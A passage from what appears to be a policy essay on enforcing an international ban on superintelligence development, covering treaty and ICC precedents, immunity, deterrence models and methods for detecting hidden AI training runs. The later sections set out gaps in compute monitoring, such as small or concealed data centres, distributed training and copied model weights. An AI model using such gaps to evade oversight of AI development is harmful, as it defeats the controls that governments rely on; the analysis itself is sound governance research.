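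If an AI treaty copied it, the engineer could work in Texas without fear of foreign police, but if she flew to a conference in Paris, France would have to arrest her. Extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries, so a treaty that required every member to adopt the same offence would remove a common obstacle. A developer who stayed in a non-party state would escape prosecution. A developer whose own government belonged to the treaty but didn't enforce it might escape too, because the duty to prosecute usually only requires a government to send the case to prosecutors, who can decide that the evidence is too weak.

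States are now negotiating a treaty of this kind on crimes against humanity, which hardly any government would openly defend. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished a draft in 2019 with a duty to extradite or prosecute. The draft then went to a UN committee that works by consensus, so a few states could hold it up. Human Rights Watch credits Mexico with getting it moving in 2022 by introducing a resolution that raised the prospect of a vote, which would have shown how few states were opposed. In late 2024, the UN General Assembly scheduled preparatory sessions for 2026 and 2027 and three-week conferences for 2028 and 2029. If negotiators keep to that timetable, they will adopt the treaty ten years after the draft was finished, and ratification will take longer.

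The Security Council can move much faster. In April 2004, a few months after a nuclear smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was exposed, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No state had to ratify it, and it binds even states that have refused to join the weapons treaties. Some governments complained that fifteen countries were legislating for the whole world. If the United States and China wanted an AI ban and the other permanent members accepted it, the Council could impose one on every state within weeks through a similar resolution.

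The main gap in Resolution 1540 is its definition of a non-state actor, which covers only people and organisations "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" and so exempts government laboratories. If an AI resolution used the same wording, a private company with a government licence or a defence contract might claim to be exempt too. Resolution 1540 also leaves penalties to each state and imposes no duty to extradite or prosecute, so a lenient country could formally comply while still letting offenders work there with little risk of punishment.

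### Universal jurisdiction

Under universal jurisdiction, any state may prosecute certain crimes, wherever they happened and whoever committed them. Piracy is the oldest example. A warship of any country may seize a pirate vessel on the high seas, and that country's courts may try the crew.

After the Second World War, states applied universal jurisdiction to atrocities. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require every party to search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes, and to try them or hand them over to another party. In 1961 an Israeli court relied partly on universal jurisdiction when it convicted Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps before the state of Israel existed.

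Advocates of an AI ban could argue that an ASI project threatens all countries, much as pirates once threatened all shipping. But pirates operate where no state is sovereign, whereas a data centre stands in a country with its own police. The legal definition of piracy also covers only acts committed for private ends by people on private ships, so it would be a poor precedent for prosecuting government projects.

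A new universal crime would need a basis in a treaty or in customary international law, which develops when states generally follow a practice and regard it as lawful or required. No government has yet banned ASI, so no such practice exists.

One country could still claim the power to try the crime on its own. Belgium did this for war crimes in 1993 and later added genocide and crimes against humanity. Victims filed complaints in Brussels against foreign leaders, including the former US president George H. W. Bush. In June 2003 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, questioned whether NATO could keep its headquarters in Belgium, and the Belgian parliament repealed the law within two months. Spain narrowed its own law in March 2014, a month after a Spanish judge sought the arrest of the former Chinese president Jiang Zemin over abuses in Tibet. A small country that charged American or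 Chinese AI executives could expect similar pressure.

Serving leaders have a separate protection from prosecution abroad. In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdoulaye Yerodia, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that allegedly incited attacks on Tutsis. Congo sued Belgium in the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, and won the Arrest Warrant case in 2002. The court held that serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers are immune from criminal proceedings in other countries, even for war crimes and crimes against humanity. It did not decide whether Belgium could claim universal jurisdiction, because Congo had dropped that argument.

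Under the judgment, the official's own country can still prosecute or waive the immunity, and some international courts can try the official despite it. After the official leaves office, other countries can prosecute for private acts during the term and for anything done before or after it.

Other officials, including scientists in a government laboratory, have a narrower protection called functional immunity. It covers only what they do on behalf of the state, but it lasts after they leave their jobs. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator, could not use it to block an extradition case over torture, mainly because Chile and the United Kingdom had both joined the UN treaty against torture. An AI treaty would need to remove functional immunity explicitly, because no court has decided whether it covers building a forbidden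 AI system on government orders. Executives of private companies normally have neither kind of immunity.

Article 27 of the Rome Statute removes official immunity before the ICC, even for a sitting president. In November 2026, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia declared at their first joint summit that they shared the aim of restraining the Court, according to AFP's *China, US, Russia issue 'Declaration toward Peace' after first summit* (2026). Reuters reports that they want its jurisdiction to exclude sitting heads of state. If the Court's member states agreed, no foreign or international court could try a sitting president for ordering a national ASI programme.

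### One country's law applied abroad

International law already allows states to punish much conduct abroad. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events outside their territory. But a state may not exercise its power inside another country without permission. A British court might convict an American developer in some circumstances, but British police could not arrest her in San Francisco without American consent.

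A state usually justifies extraterritorial jurisdiction by a link such as the offender's nationality or harmful effects at home. It can also rely on the protective principle, which lets it punish foreigners for threatening its security or essential functions, for example by forging its currency. The principle seems a strong fit for ASI if one accepts the advocates' view of the danger. ControlAI's draft does not rely on it, although the draft defines superintelligence as a threat to British security.

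In October 2026 the British government sought a different kind of power over foreign developers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article critical of the plan, describes a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refused. Jurisdiction would depend on supply, so a developer could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used its AI model.

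Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. The article also warns that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers released 7% of models later in the United Kingdom than in the United States, or withheld them from the United Kingdom. That figure can't show how companies would respond to the new clause, but Britain does depend on foreign models, and a developer that disliked a British order could withdraw its products. Inspectors would also need American consent to enter a developer's offices in California. The clause would do little about a company that built ASI for its own use and had no British customers.

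American export controls have more force because the whole industry needs American technology. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to send China many advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC in Taiwan has to follow American rules on what it sells to China. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The offence is supplying chips, not building a dangerous system, so a developer that already has enough chips can carry on.

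### What an AI treaty could borrow from the ICC

A company could break the rules in a lenient country and sell the result in a strict one. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Oscar Pearce, a legal researcher at the Australian National University, calls this the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole". Pearce argues that some international oversight is necessary because no single country can be expected to review everything an AI company does abroad, and recommends that the drafters of an AI treaty study the ICC.

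People who design AI treaties usually look to arms control bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Pearce considers this too narrow, because those bodies mainly deal with governments, while private companies and individual researchers are likely to do most AI development. The ICC is the leading example of an international institution that enforces obligations on individuals.

Pearce thinks an AI treaty could adopt the principle of complementarity, which gives national courts the first chance to prosecute, so that drafters need not invent a system of jurisdiction. Pearce recommends Part 9 of the Rome Statute, which sets out how member states must help with arrests and evidence, because the data centre, the developers and the company behind an illegal run might be in different countries. Drafters could also learn from the International Criminal Court's long disputes over sovereignty,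 regional bias and legitimacy.

Pearce acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The ICC tries people, but an AI treaty would mainly have to regulate companies. Genocide and war crimes may also reasonably seem far more heinous than exceeding a development limit. The Court draws frequent criticism even for the work it was set up to do, and Pearce thinks states are unlikely ever to give an international criminal court jurisdiction over dangerous AI development. The argument also assumes that states have already agreed on a treaty. For penalties, Pearce points to the European Union's AI Act, which backs its ban on certain AI systems with fines of up to €35 million.

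Part 9 would be worth copying, though it does not bind non-party states. Complementarity would need major changes, because the ICC's version is too slow. Under Article 18, after the prosecutor announces an investigation, a state has a month to reply that it is investigating the matter itself. If the state asks, the prosecutor must then defer to it unless the judges decide otherwise, and can normally review that deferral only after six months. This delay may be tolerable when the crime is over, but the engineer's training run takes ten weeks, and the MIRI team thinks a Chinese company would need about six months to catch up with a paused American industry. An AI court would need the power to stop a run before its jurisdiction is settled, and states have never given the ICC a comparable power.

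### Three training runs

Suppose an American company trains a prohibited model in Texas, on its American executives' orders. The ICC could not try them without a Security Council referral, which the United States would veto. If the United States had joined a suppression treaty, its own prosecutors would have a duty to act and could reach the suspects, documents and chips. If it had not joined, the executives would be safe at home but would risk arrest in every member state they visited. Some would accept that risk to build the most valuable technology in history. The British clause might give Britain a right to demand tests, but not to halt the training run. Only American law could reliably halt it, so in this case whether a bill like Sanders and Casar's becomes law matters more than what the ICC's members decide.

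Suppose the same company rents a data centre in Norway, which is a member of the ICC. Norway would need only an ordinary statute to stop the training run, because a state can enforce its criminal law against anyone on its territory. Police could enter the building, switch off the machines and arrest the local staff.

The executives would still be in California, and the United States would probably refuse to extradite them if their conduct was legal there. The ICC might be able to charge them anyway. Myanmar is not a member, but Bangladesh is, and Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya there. The Court's judges held that it has jurisdiction if part of a crime is committed on a member's territory. In 2024 the prosecutor requested a warrant for Myanmar's military leader on this basis, as Justice in Conflict describes. By the same reasoning, executives who direct a training run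 from California might commit part of the crime in Norway, where the chips are. But this would work only if Norway had accepted the new crime and the members had not exempted citizens of non-member states. The company could also avoid the problem by renting chips in another country, so this kind of enforcement depends on nearly every country with large data centres having a similar law.

A Chinese state laboratory that trains the model in China, with Chinese staff, would be the hardest to prosecute. China is not a member of the ICC and would veto a referral. A resolution modelled on 1540 would not cover the laboratory, because it acts under state authority. If China joined a suppression treaty, its prosecutors would have to charge scientists for following government orders. Syria is a discouraging precedent. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators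 later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons, but the Assad government is not known to have prosecuted anyone for it.

Another country could arrest the Chinese scientists if they travelled there, but they would claim functional immunity, and the leader who approved the project would have full immunity while in office. An American military project would be almost as hard to prosecute, for the same reasons. If a major power builds ASI itself, other governments will have to pressure the state, because they are unlikely to get the people responsible into court.

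## Whether suspects would be arrested and convicted

If the ICC charged the American executives who rented the Norwegian data centre, it could not send officers to California to arrest them, because it has no police force. It has to ask governments to make arrests, search buildings and hand over documents. Antonio Cassese, the first president of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, called that court a "giant without arms and legs", and Völkerrechtsblog applies the description to the ICC.

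### From a warrant to a verdict

The prosecutor asks the pre-trial judges for an arrest warrant, which they issue if there are reasonable grounds to believe the suspect committed a crime. The Court then sends the warrant to states where the suspect might be. Part 9 of the Rome Statute obliges members to arrest suspects and surrender them to The Hague. A national judge checks the suspect's identity and the legality of the arrest, but may not reconsider whether the Court should have issued the warrant. Non-party states have no duty to help unless they agree to or the Security Council requires it.

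After the surrender, the pre-trial judges decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Article 63 requires the accused to be present at the trial. In November 2025 judges confirmed charges against the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony in his absence, twenty years after the court issued the warrant, but the court can't try him until he is in custody.

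American suspects may have extra protection. Article 98 bars the Court from asking a state to surrender someone if doing so would make the state break certain agreements with another country. In the 2000s the United States persuaded about a hundred governments to promise not to hand over Americans. Many lawyers doubt that Article 98 covers such broad promises, and most European Union countries refused to make them. France would therefore be more likely than many other countries to surrender an American AI executive.

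The prosecutor also needs evidence, and a government can withhold documents on national security grounds. The case against Uhuru Kenyatta, accused of organising violence after Kenya's 2007 election, collapsed in 2014 although he had come to The Hague voluntarily. Witnesses had withdrawn or changed their accounts, and Kenya's government, which Kenyatta led by then, had not supplied the financial and telephone records the prosecutor wanted. In an AI case, the crucial evidence would be the training records, which the company would hold and its government might classify.

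### Who ends up in The Hague

According to *What is the International Criminal Court?* (van den Berg, 2026), the Court's judges had issued 68 arrest warrants by October 2026, and its budget for the year was about €196 million. On 12 November, the *International Criminal Court case tracker*, a public spreadsheet, listed 77 defendants, counting one man twice because he faced two cases. Of these, 33 were listed as at large, although a few may be dead or in a national prison, and only two were awaiting trial in custody or under a summons. Fifteen had been found guilty, and 27 no longer faced charges, for reasons such as death, acquittal or a failed case.

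Five of those fifteen people tampered with witnesses in one trial. The other ten committed atrocities as members of armed groups in five African countries. The Court has never convicted an official of a major power.

The number of ICC suspects at large has more than doubled in three years. The ICC's *The Court Today* (2023) counted 15 in November 2023, and *The Court Today* (2024) counted 20 in June 2024. By late October 2026, the ICC's website showed 34. The true figure is probably higher, because Asharq Al-Awsat's *Rule of Law 'Routinely Challenged', Says ICC Head* reported that the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, said "numerous" other warrants remain secret.

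Secrecy helped the Court get Khaled El Hishri, a former senior official at Mitiga Prison in Tripoli, arrested. His warrant was under seal, so he had no warning when German police arrested him in July 2025 on charges including murder, torture and rape. He was in The Hague by 1 December, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action. His trial is due to open in May 2027, almost two years after the arrest (Akane, 2026, *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*). That wait is far longer than the ten weeks the engineer's training run takes.

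Italian police arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem in Turin in January 2025 on the Court's warrant. He had allegedly run prisons in Tripoli, including Mitiga. Two days later an appeal court in Rome ordered his release because the police had not first gone through the justice ministry, and the government flew him home on a state aircraft. Ministers said they had expelled him because he was dangerous, but critics suspected them of protecting Italy's cooperation with Libya on migration. The Court's judges found that Italy had broken its duty to cooperate, but they have no power to fine a state.

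Other members have let more prominent suspects go. Akane reports that in March 2026 judges referred a member state to the Assembly for failing to arrest Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, while he was on its territory. She did not name the country, but Putin had visited Tajikistan, then a member in good standing, in October 2025. The warrant has still restricted his travel. He stayed away from summits in South Africa in 2023 and Brazil in 2025, both of which would have had a duty to arrest him.

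A suspect can also lose protection when politics at home change. Philippine police arrested the former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, after his family fell out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Duterte had taken the Philippines out of the Court in 2019, but the judges could still try crimes committed while the country was a member. An AI executive protected by one government might be arrested under the next.

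Courts without police can get many more suspects arrested when powerful states support them. The Yugoslavia tribunal indicted 161 people and had no fugitives left by 2011. Serbia had to cooperate with the tribunal to receive American aid and to progress towards European Union membership. It handed over its former president, Slobodan Milošević, in June 2001, a day before a conference of aid donors. An AI court with American and Chinese backing could probably get smaller countries to hand over most suspects in the same way.

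### The campaign against the Court

The ICC is in the opposite position, because the United States is trying to dismantle it. President Trump authorised sanctions on its staff in February 2025, after the Court issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By November 2026 nine of its eighteen judges were under sanctions. Nicolas Guillou, a sanctioned French judge, told *Le Monde* in 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Akane, who was sanctioned in August 2026, addressed the UN General Assembly in a recorded message instead of travelling to New York. The Court's members moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague, partly because sanctioned officials and some delegates might have been unable to attend, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties*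 (2026).

Human Rights Watch's *Briefing Note for the Twenty-Fourth Session* (2025) describes injunctions from American courts that let two academics and two activists resume work with the Court, and a licence that allowed one prosecutor to continue working on Darfur.

On 9 October 2026 Washington imposed sanctions on the Court itself, cutting it off from American banks, technology companies and dollars (Quell, *‘Piece by piece’*, 2026). A temporary licence lets it keep operating for 180 days, until 7 April 2027. The State Department said this would give members time to make progress on American concerns (Xinhua, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026). Other licences cover pensions, detainees, and telecommunications and business software (Treasury notice, quoted in Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026). The software licence reduces the disruption, but the Treasury can revoke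 it. The European Union could forbid European companies to comply with the sanctions, a step the Dutch foreign minister has called the "nuclear option".

Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad announced their withdrawal from the International Criminal Court in the year before September 2026, according to *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026). Chad cited a phone call in which an American official had asked it to reconsider its membership. Nauru and then Tajikistan followed (Reuters, *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push*, 2026), but Hungary reversed its decision to leave. The Court also has a leadership crisis because its members voted to remove its chief prosecutor.

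Russia has gone further than the United States by convicting ICC officials in their absence. In December 2025 a Russian court sentenced nine of the Court's elected officials to between three and a half and fifteen years in prison. China had been quieter until November 2026, when it joined Russia and the United States in declaring that the immunity of state officials is "of paramount importance" and that international courts "must not abuse their jurisdiction", as quoted in The Insider's *Leaders of Russia, China, and U.S. adopt “peace declaration”* (2026). Trump said afterwards that China had agreed for the first time to condemn the Court's overreach, according to AFP's *Trump says International Criminal Court 'out of control'* (2026).

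Justice in Conflict cites Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, as saying that the United States wants an end to the investigation in Palestine, besides the exemptions it seeks from the Court's jurisdiction. Reuters reports that a contact group of up to eleven states will handle the talks, which members unanimously approved in December. The group will seek an end to the sanctions but cannot make decisions for the other members.

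The dispute suggests that Washington would respond similarly if the Court charged the head of a leading American AI developer. It imposed these sanctions over possible cases against its soldiers and an ally, and it would have at least as much reason to protect a company it considered vital to its economy and defence. China would have similar reasons to protect its own developers. The Court would also be prosecuting the technology industry while depending on its software. Members that wanted to add an AI crime would be asking the Court to confront its two most powerful opponents while it was in danger of losing its bank accounts.

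### A gene-editing scientist and a nuclear smuggling network

National courts would do most of the work because they have police, prisons and the power to demand documents. Their record with dangerous research is mixed and depends heavily on what the government in power wants.

He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the work online, then deleted the article as scientists around the world condemned the experiment. China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos but no specific criminal offence. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). It gave two colleagues lesser sentences. China later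 made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

He Jiankui's case is encouraging for advocates of an AI ban, because it shows that China will imprison an ambitious scientist without a treaty or foreign pressure to extradite. But the authorities acted only after a journalist had found the trial's registration and He Jiankui had announced the births himself. By then the twins had been born and another woman was pregnant with a third edited child.

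Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through suppliers in several countries. He had already escaped punishment once. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons. In 2003 investigators found centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya, and the network fell apart. Its members fared very differently:

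| Person | Country that dealt with the case | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Q. Khan | Pakistan | Confessed on television in 2004, received a pardon the next day and spent about five years under house arrest |
| B. S. A. Tahir, Khan's main business partner | Malaysia | Spent four years in detention without trial, until 2008 |
| Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, engineers | Switzerland | Reached a plea deal in 2012; the sons had already served their sentences while awaiting trial, and the father's was suspended |
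| Gotthard Lerch, engineer | Germany | Received five and a half years in 2008, after a first trial had collapsed |
| Gerhard Wisser, businessman | South Africa | Pleaded guilty in 2007 and received a suspended prison sentence with three years of house arrest |

Khan did more damage than any of his suppliers but was never tried for it. President Pervez Musharraf had little reason to allow a trial, because Pakistanis regarded Khan as a hero for helping to build the bomb and a trial might have exposed what the army knew. The United States wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and did not insist on one. Pakistan never let American or UN investigators question Khan directly.

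The Tinners' work with the CIA complicated the Swiss case. In 2007 the Swiss government destroyed much of the evidence, including designs for nuclear weapons, saying it was too dangerous to keep. An AI prosecution could run into the same problem, since the model weights and code that prove the crime could let someone else repeat it. In Malaysia, a factory had made thousands of centrifuge parts, but the police concluded that the company had broken no Malaysian law.

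A. Q. Khan was indispensable to his government in a way that He Jiankui was not. That difference, rather than the seriousness of what they did or the sentences available, explains why He went to prison and Khan went home. The head of a leading AI laboratory today looks much more like Khan, because politicians associate the laboratory's work with national strength and the state wouldn't want its secrets disclosed in court. A start-up that broke a ban its own government strongly supported would be closer to He. A treaty could put large laboratories in the same position as that start-up only if the United States and China came to see an ASI project on their own soil as a threat to themselves.

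### What would deter a developer

Punishment might still prevent some projects even with few convictions, if enough people feared it. *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), by Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons, was the first systematic attempt to measure such an effect for the ICC. Jo and Simmons tested whether governments and rebel groups in countries with a history of civil war deliberately killed fewer civilians once the country joined the Court or the Court became active there. They adjusted statistically for other influences, such as the severity of the conflict.

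Governments that had joined the Court killed fewer civilians, and its investigations and warrants also had a restraining effect. The results were weaker for rebels, except for groups that wanted recognition at home or abroad. Jo and Simmons distinguish fear of prison from "social deterrence", the fear of losing aid, allies or public support. Social deterrence can work even when arrests are rare.

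The study's obvious weakness is that governments choose whether to join the Court, and those that do may already intend to behave better. Jo and Simmons try to adjust for this statistically, but no adjustment can fully replace an experiment. Their data also end years before the present sanctions, and a general who thought in 2010 that the Court was growing stronger might reasonably think otherwise now.

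AI executives should be easier to deter than commanders in some ways, because they own shares and houses, have children at foreign schools, and fly abroad to meet customers and investors. Since the 1990s, for example, American prosecutors have charged many foreign executives with fixing prices, and dozens have agreed to serve time in American prisons, partly because they would otherwise have had to avoid travel for years. Romano Pisciotti, an Italian who had helped to fix the price of marine hoses, did not agree to do so. German police arrested him in 2013 while he was changing planes at Frankfurt airport, and Germany extradited him to the United States.

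Pisciotti had no powerful government behind him. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which had charged her with bank fraud. China detained two Canadians within days and released them almost three years later, only when American prosecutors made a deal that let Meng go home. Most governments would consider her case before arresting the head of a Chinese AI laboratory, and American executives could expect their own government to apply pressure too.

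The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on crime in general in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that people respond much more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. If so, whether the sentence is 20 years, as in the American bill, or life, as in the British one, matters less than the chance that anyone finds the project.

Even if humanity survived, a developer who built and controlled a superintelligence might, unlike a price-fixer, become too powerful to arrest. Deterrence therefore has to come from the prospect of being stopped before the project succeeds.

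The chance of prison needed to deter a developer varies from one developer to another. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities stop the project and imprison the developer before it succeeds, and *q* the chance that it would succeed if they didn't. Let *G* be how much she values success and *S* how much she dreads prison. Going ahead has an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*qG* and an expected loss of *pS*, so prison deters her only if *p* is greater than *qG*/(*qG* + *S*).

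Suppose a founder and a salaried engineer both give the project a 10% chance of success. The founder values success a hundred times as much as she dreads prison, so she will go ahead unless the chance of getting caught in time is above 91%. The engineer values success only as much as she dreads prison, so a chance above 9% will deter her. If arrest were also certain when the project simply didn't work, the founder's threshold would fall by only about one percentage point, but the engineer would be deterred whatever the chance of getting caught in time.

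Real people don't calculate like this, and ambitious founders probably overestimate their chances. But the gap between the two figures is so large that the conclusion holds even with considerable error. Criminal law could deter the engineers, chip suppliers and lenders that a large project needs, even if it didn't deter the founder. It would be less effective if AI systems did most of the research, because a founder would then need fewer people willing to risk prison. It would also do little to stop a government project whose staff expected the state to protect them, because *S* would be close to zero.

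A ban could also work by reassuring developers that it was stopping everyone else from building superintelligence. Those who work on it only because they expect others to build it anyway would then lose that reason. A few visible prosecutions might persuade them better than a severe penalty that is not enforced, but a single credible rumour of a secret project could undo that reassurance.

Longer prison sentences would do little to make up for poor detection. If the founder dreaded the punishment twice as much, it would still take an 83% chance of getting caught to deter her, down from 91%. Inspectors would have to find at least five in six projects before the projects succeeded.

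## How hidden AI development would be found

To stop five in six secret projects, inspectors would have to find the computers before anyone used them. If they waited for signs of a training run, they would often arrive after it had finished. According to figures from Scher and colleagues, 10,000 H100 chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. A run that only just crossed the limit would probably be harmless, since Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect danger.

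The draft therefore calls for controls on the chips themselves. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, register existing ones, and keep every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a monitored site. To catch what the chip controls miss, the draft adds interviews, whistleblower protection, national intelligence, short-notice inspections and limits on research. Article II presumes that unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove a hidden project's purpose.

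### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to follow because so few factories make them. Aaron Scher (2025), the draft's lead author, guessed in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips. Under Article VI, inspectors would track each AI chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until it reached a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

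*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and also finds this layer fairly strong. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a secret factory for frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to build. Smugglers could still divert chips on their way to a data centre. China is also developing its own supply chain, which foreign governments may find harder to monitor than TSMC's.

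Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Chinese owners held about 1.1 million, and a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners held 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. One per cent of those would be enough for a cluster of 10,000 chips.

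Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't show where the chip is. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it limited its search to large sites and public sources. A government could demand sales records and send the police.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace. They often leave no formal records for investigators to follow, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The buyers of smuggled chips would also be the least likely to declare them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but they give no source for this tenfold range.

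Article V gives each member 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, with its location, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available. Owners could keep their chips, but would have to house them in declared facilities and give two weeks' notice before moving them. Even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. The 120-day deadline may be too short, since the draft's appendix allows authorities two years to find the smallest clusters. They would be expected to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100.

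### What shows from outside

If an owner doesn't register a cluster, inspectors have to look for the building. The table combines the MIRI team's training times with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what each size of cluster looks like. The training times assume a lower numerical precision than the earlier example of the engineer, so the chips work about twice as fast.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an observer could see |
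| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | 3 hours | A very large site with major electrical equipment |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years | Nothing distinctive |

Satellites are useful mainly for the top two rows. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. They warn that this is a single study, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But cooling explains the difference. A data centre above about 10 MW needs heavy cooling equipment that few other buildings of its size have, while a smaller one can use the same equipment as a supermarket.

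Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, so inspectors could visit them all. Inspectors would also have to check other heavy users of electricity, and the MIRI team suggests sending someone to every aluminium smelter. But 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, as do many ordinary businesses, so small data centres would be harder to pick out.

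The engineer's thousand chips would fall into this gap. At the faster precision, her run of 3×10²⁴ FLOP would take about five weeks, and the building housing the chips would look from above like any other air-conditioned building. Inspectors would probably have to find her through sales records or a report from a colleague.

These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that well-hidden data centres with good security would be hard to find through inspections, satellite images and supplier records. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a state might be able to generate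 the necessary power secretly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an undersea data centre is technically feasible, though only under demanding conditions, and that no single detection method can rule one out.

A developer could also train a model across many small sites instead of at one large one. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that such training could exceed the MIRI limit, and recommends chip registries, whistleblower programmes and limits on memory as the main remedies. The draft already limits a cluster's memory as well as its computing capacity, so it may be somewhat harder to evade than Rahman's model implies.

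Spreading out the work makes training less efficient and requires more chips, which a good register would make harder to obtain. Some sceptics still think distributed training defeats the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the view of a critic, Mueller, that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computers. That goes too far for now, but the ability to see the largest training runs could disappear within a decade if methods for distributing them keep improving.

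How hard it is to find hidden development depends heavily on where the limit is. Aguirre's programme and a later plan from Miotti's group both set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. At the speeds in the table, anyone breaking that limit in secret would have to hide 100,000 H100s for almost four months. A higher limit is much easier to enforce, but it permits much more capable systems.

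### Inside the declared sites

At declared sites, inspectors would know where the chips were but would have to check what the chips were being used for. Article IV covers training runs above 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about a week. The developer would have to submit the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

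Article VII covers everything else the chips do. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat a sample of the declared work on other machines and compare the results. If these checks were inadequate, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this last resort makes declared sites manageable, because inspectors can verify that a machine has no power even if they can't verify what it is computing.

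But switching off the chips would also end their legitimate use, so governments would want the other checks to work. In the 2025 talk, Scher said research on verifying what chips do was at an early stage. Chips could in principle record their own activity, but today's security features would not stop a government from tampering with chips it owned. The MIRI team expects reliable versions to take another two to five years to develop.

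Military data centres are a more serious gap. Article VII allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, which is where a rival government would expect a secret project to be. Barnett finds some encouragement in the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring despite deep distrust. But missiles are easier to show to a rival than military computers, because inspectors can count missiles without learning what a country's intelligence agencies know. Inspection methods that reveal less information might help.

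These detection methods work best before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett writes that training a frontier system may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Its weights are files that someone can copy, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. If a dangerous model escaped the controls, inspectors would have to search for the small clusters near the bottom of the table instead of the large ones at the top.

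### Informants, spies and inspections

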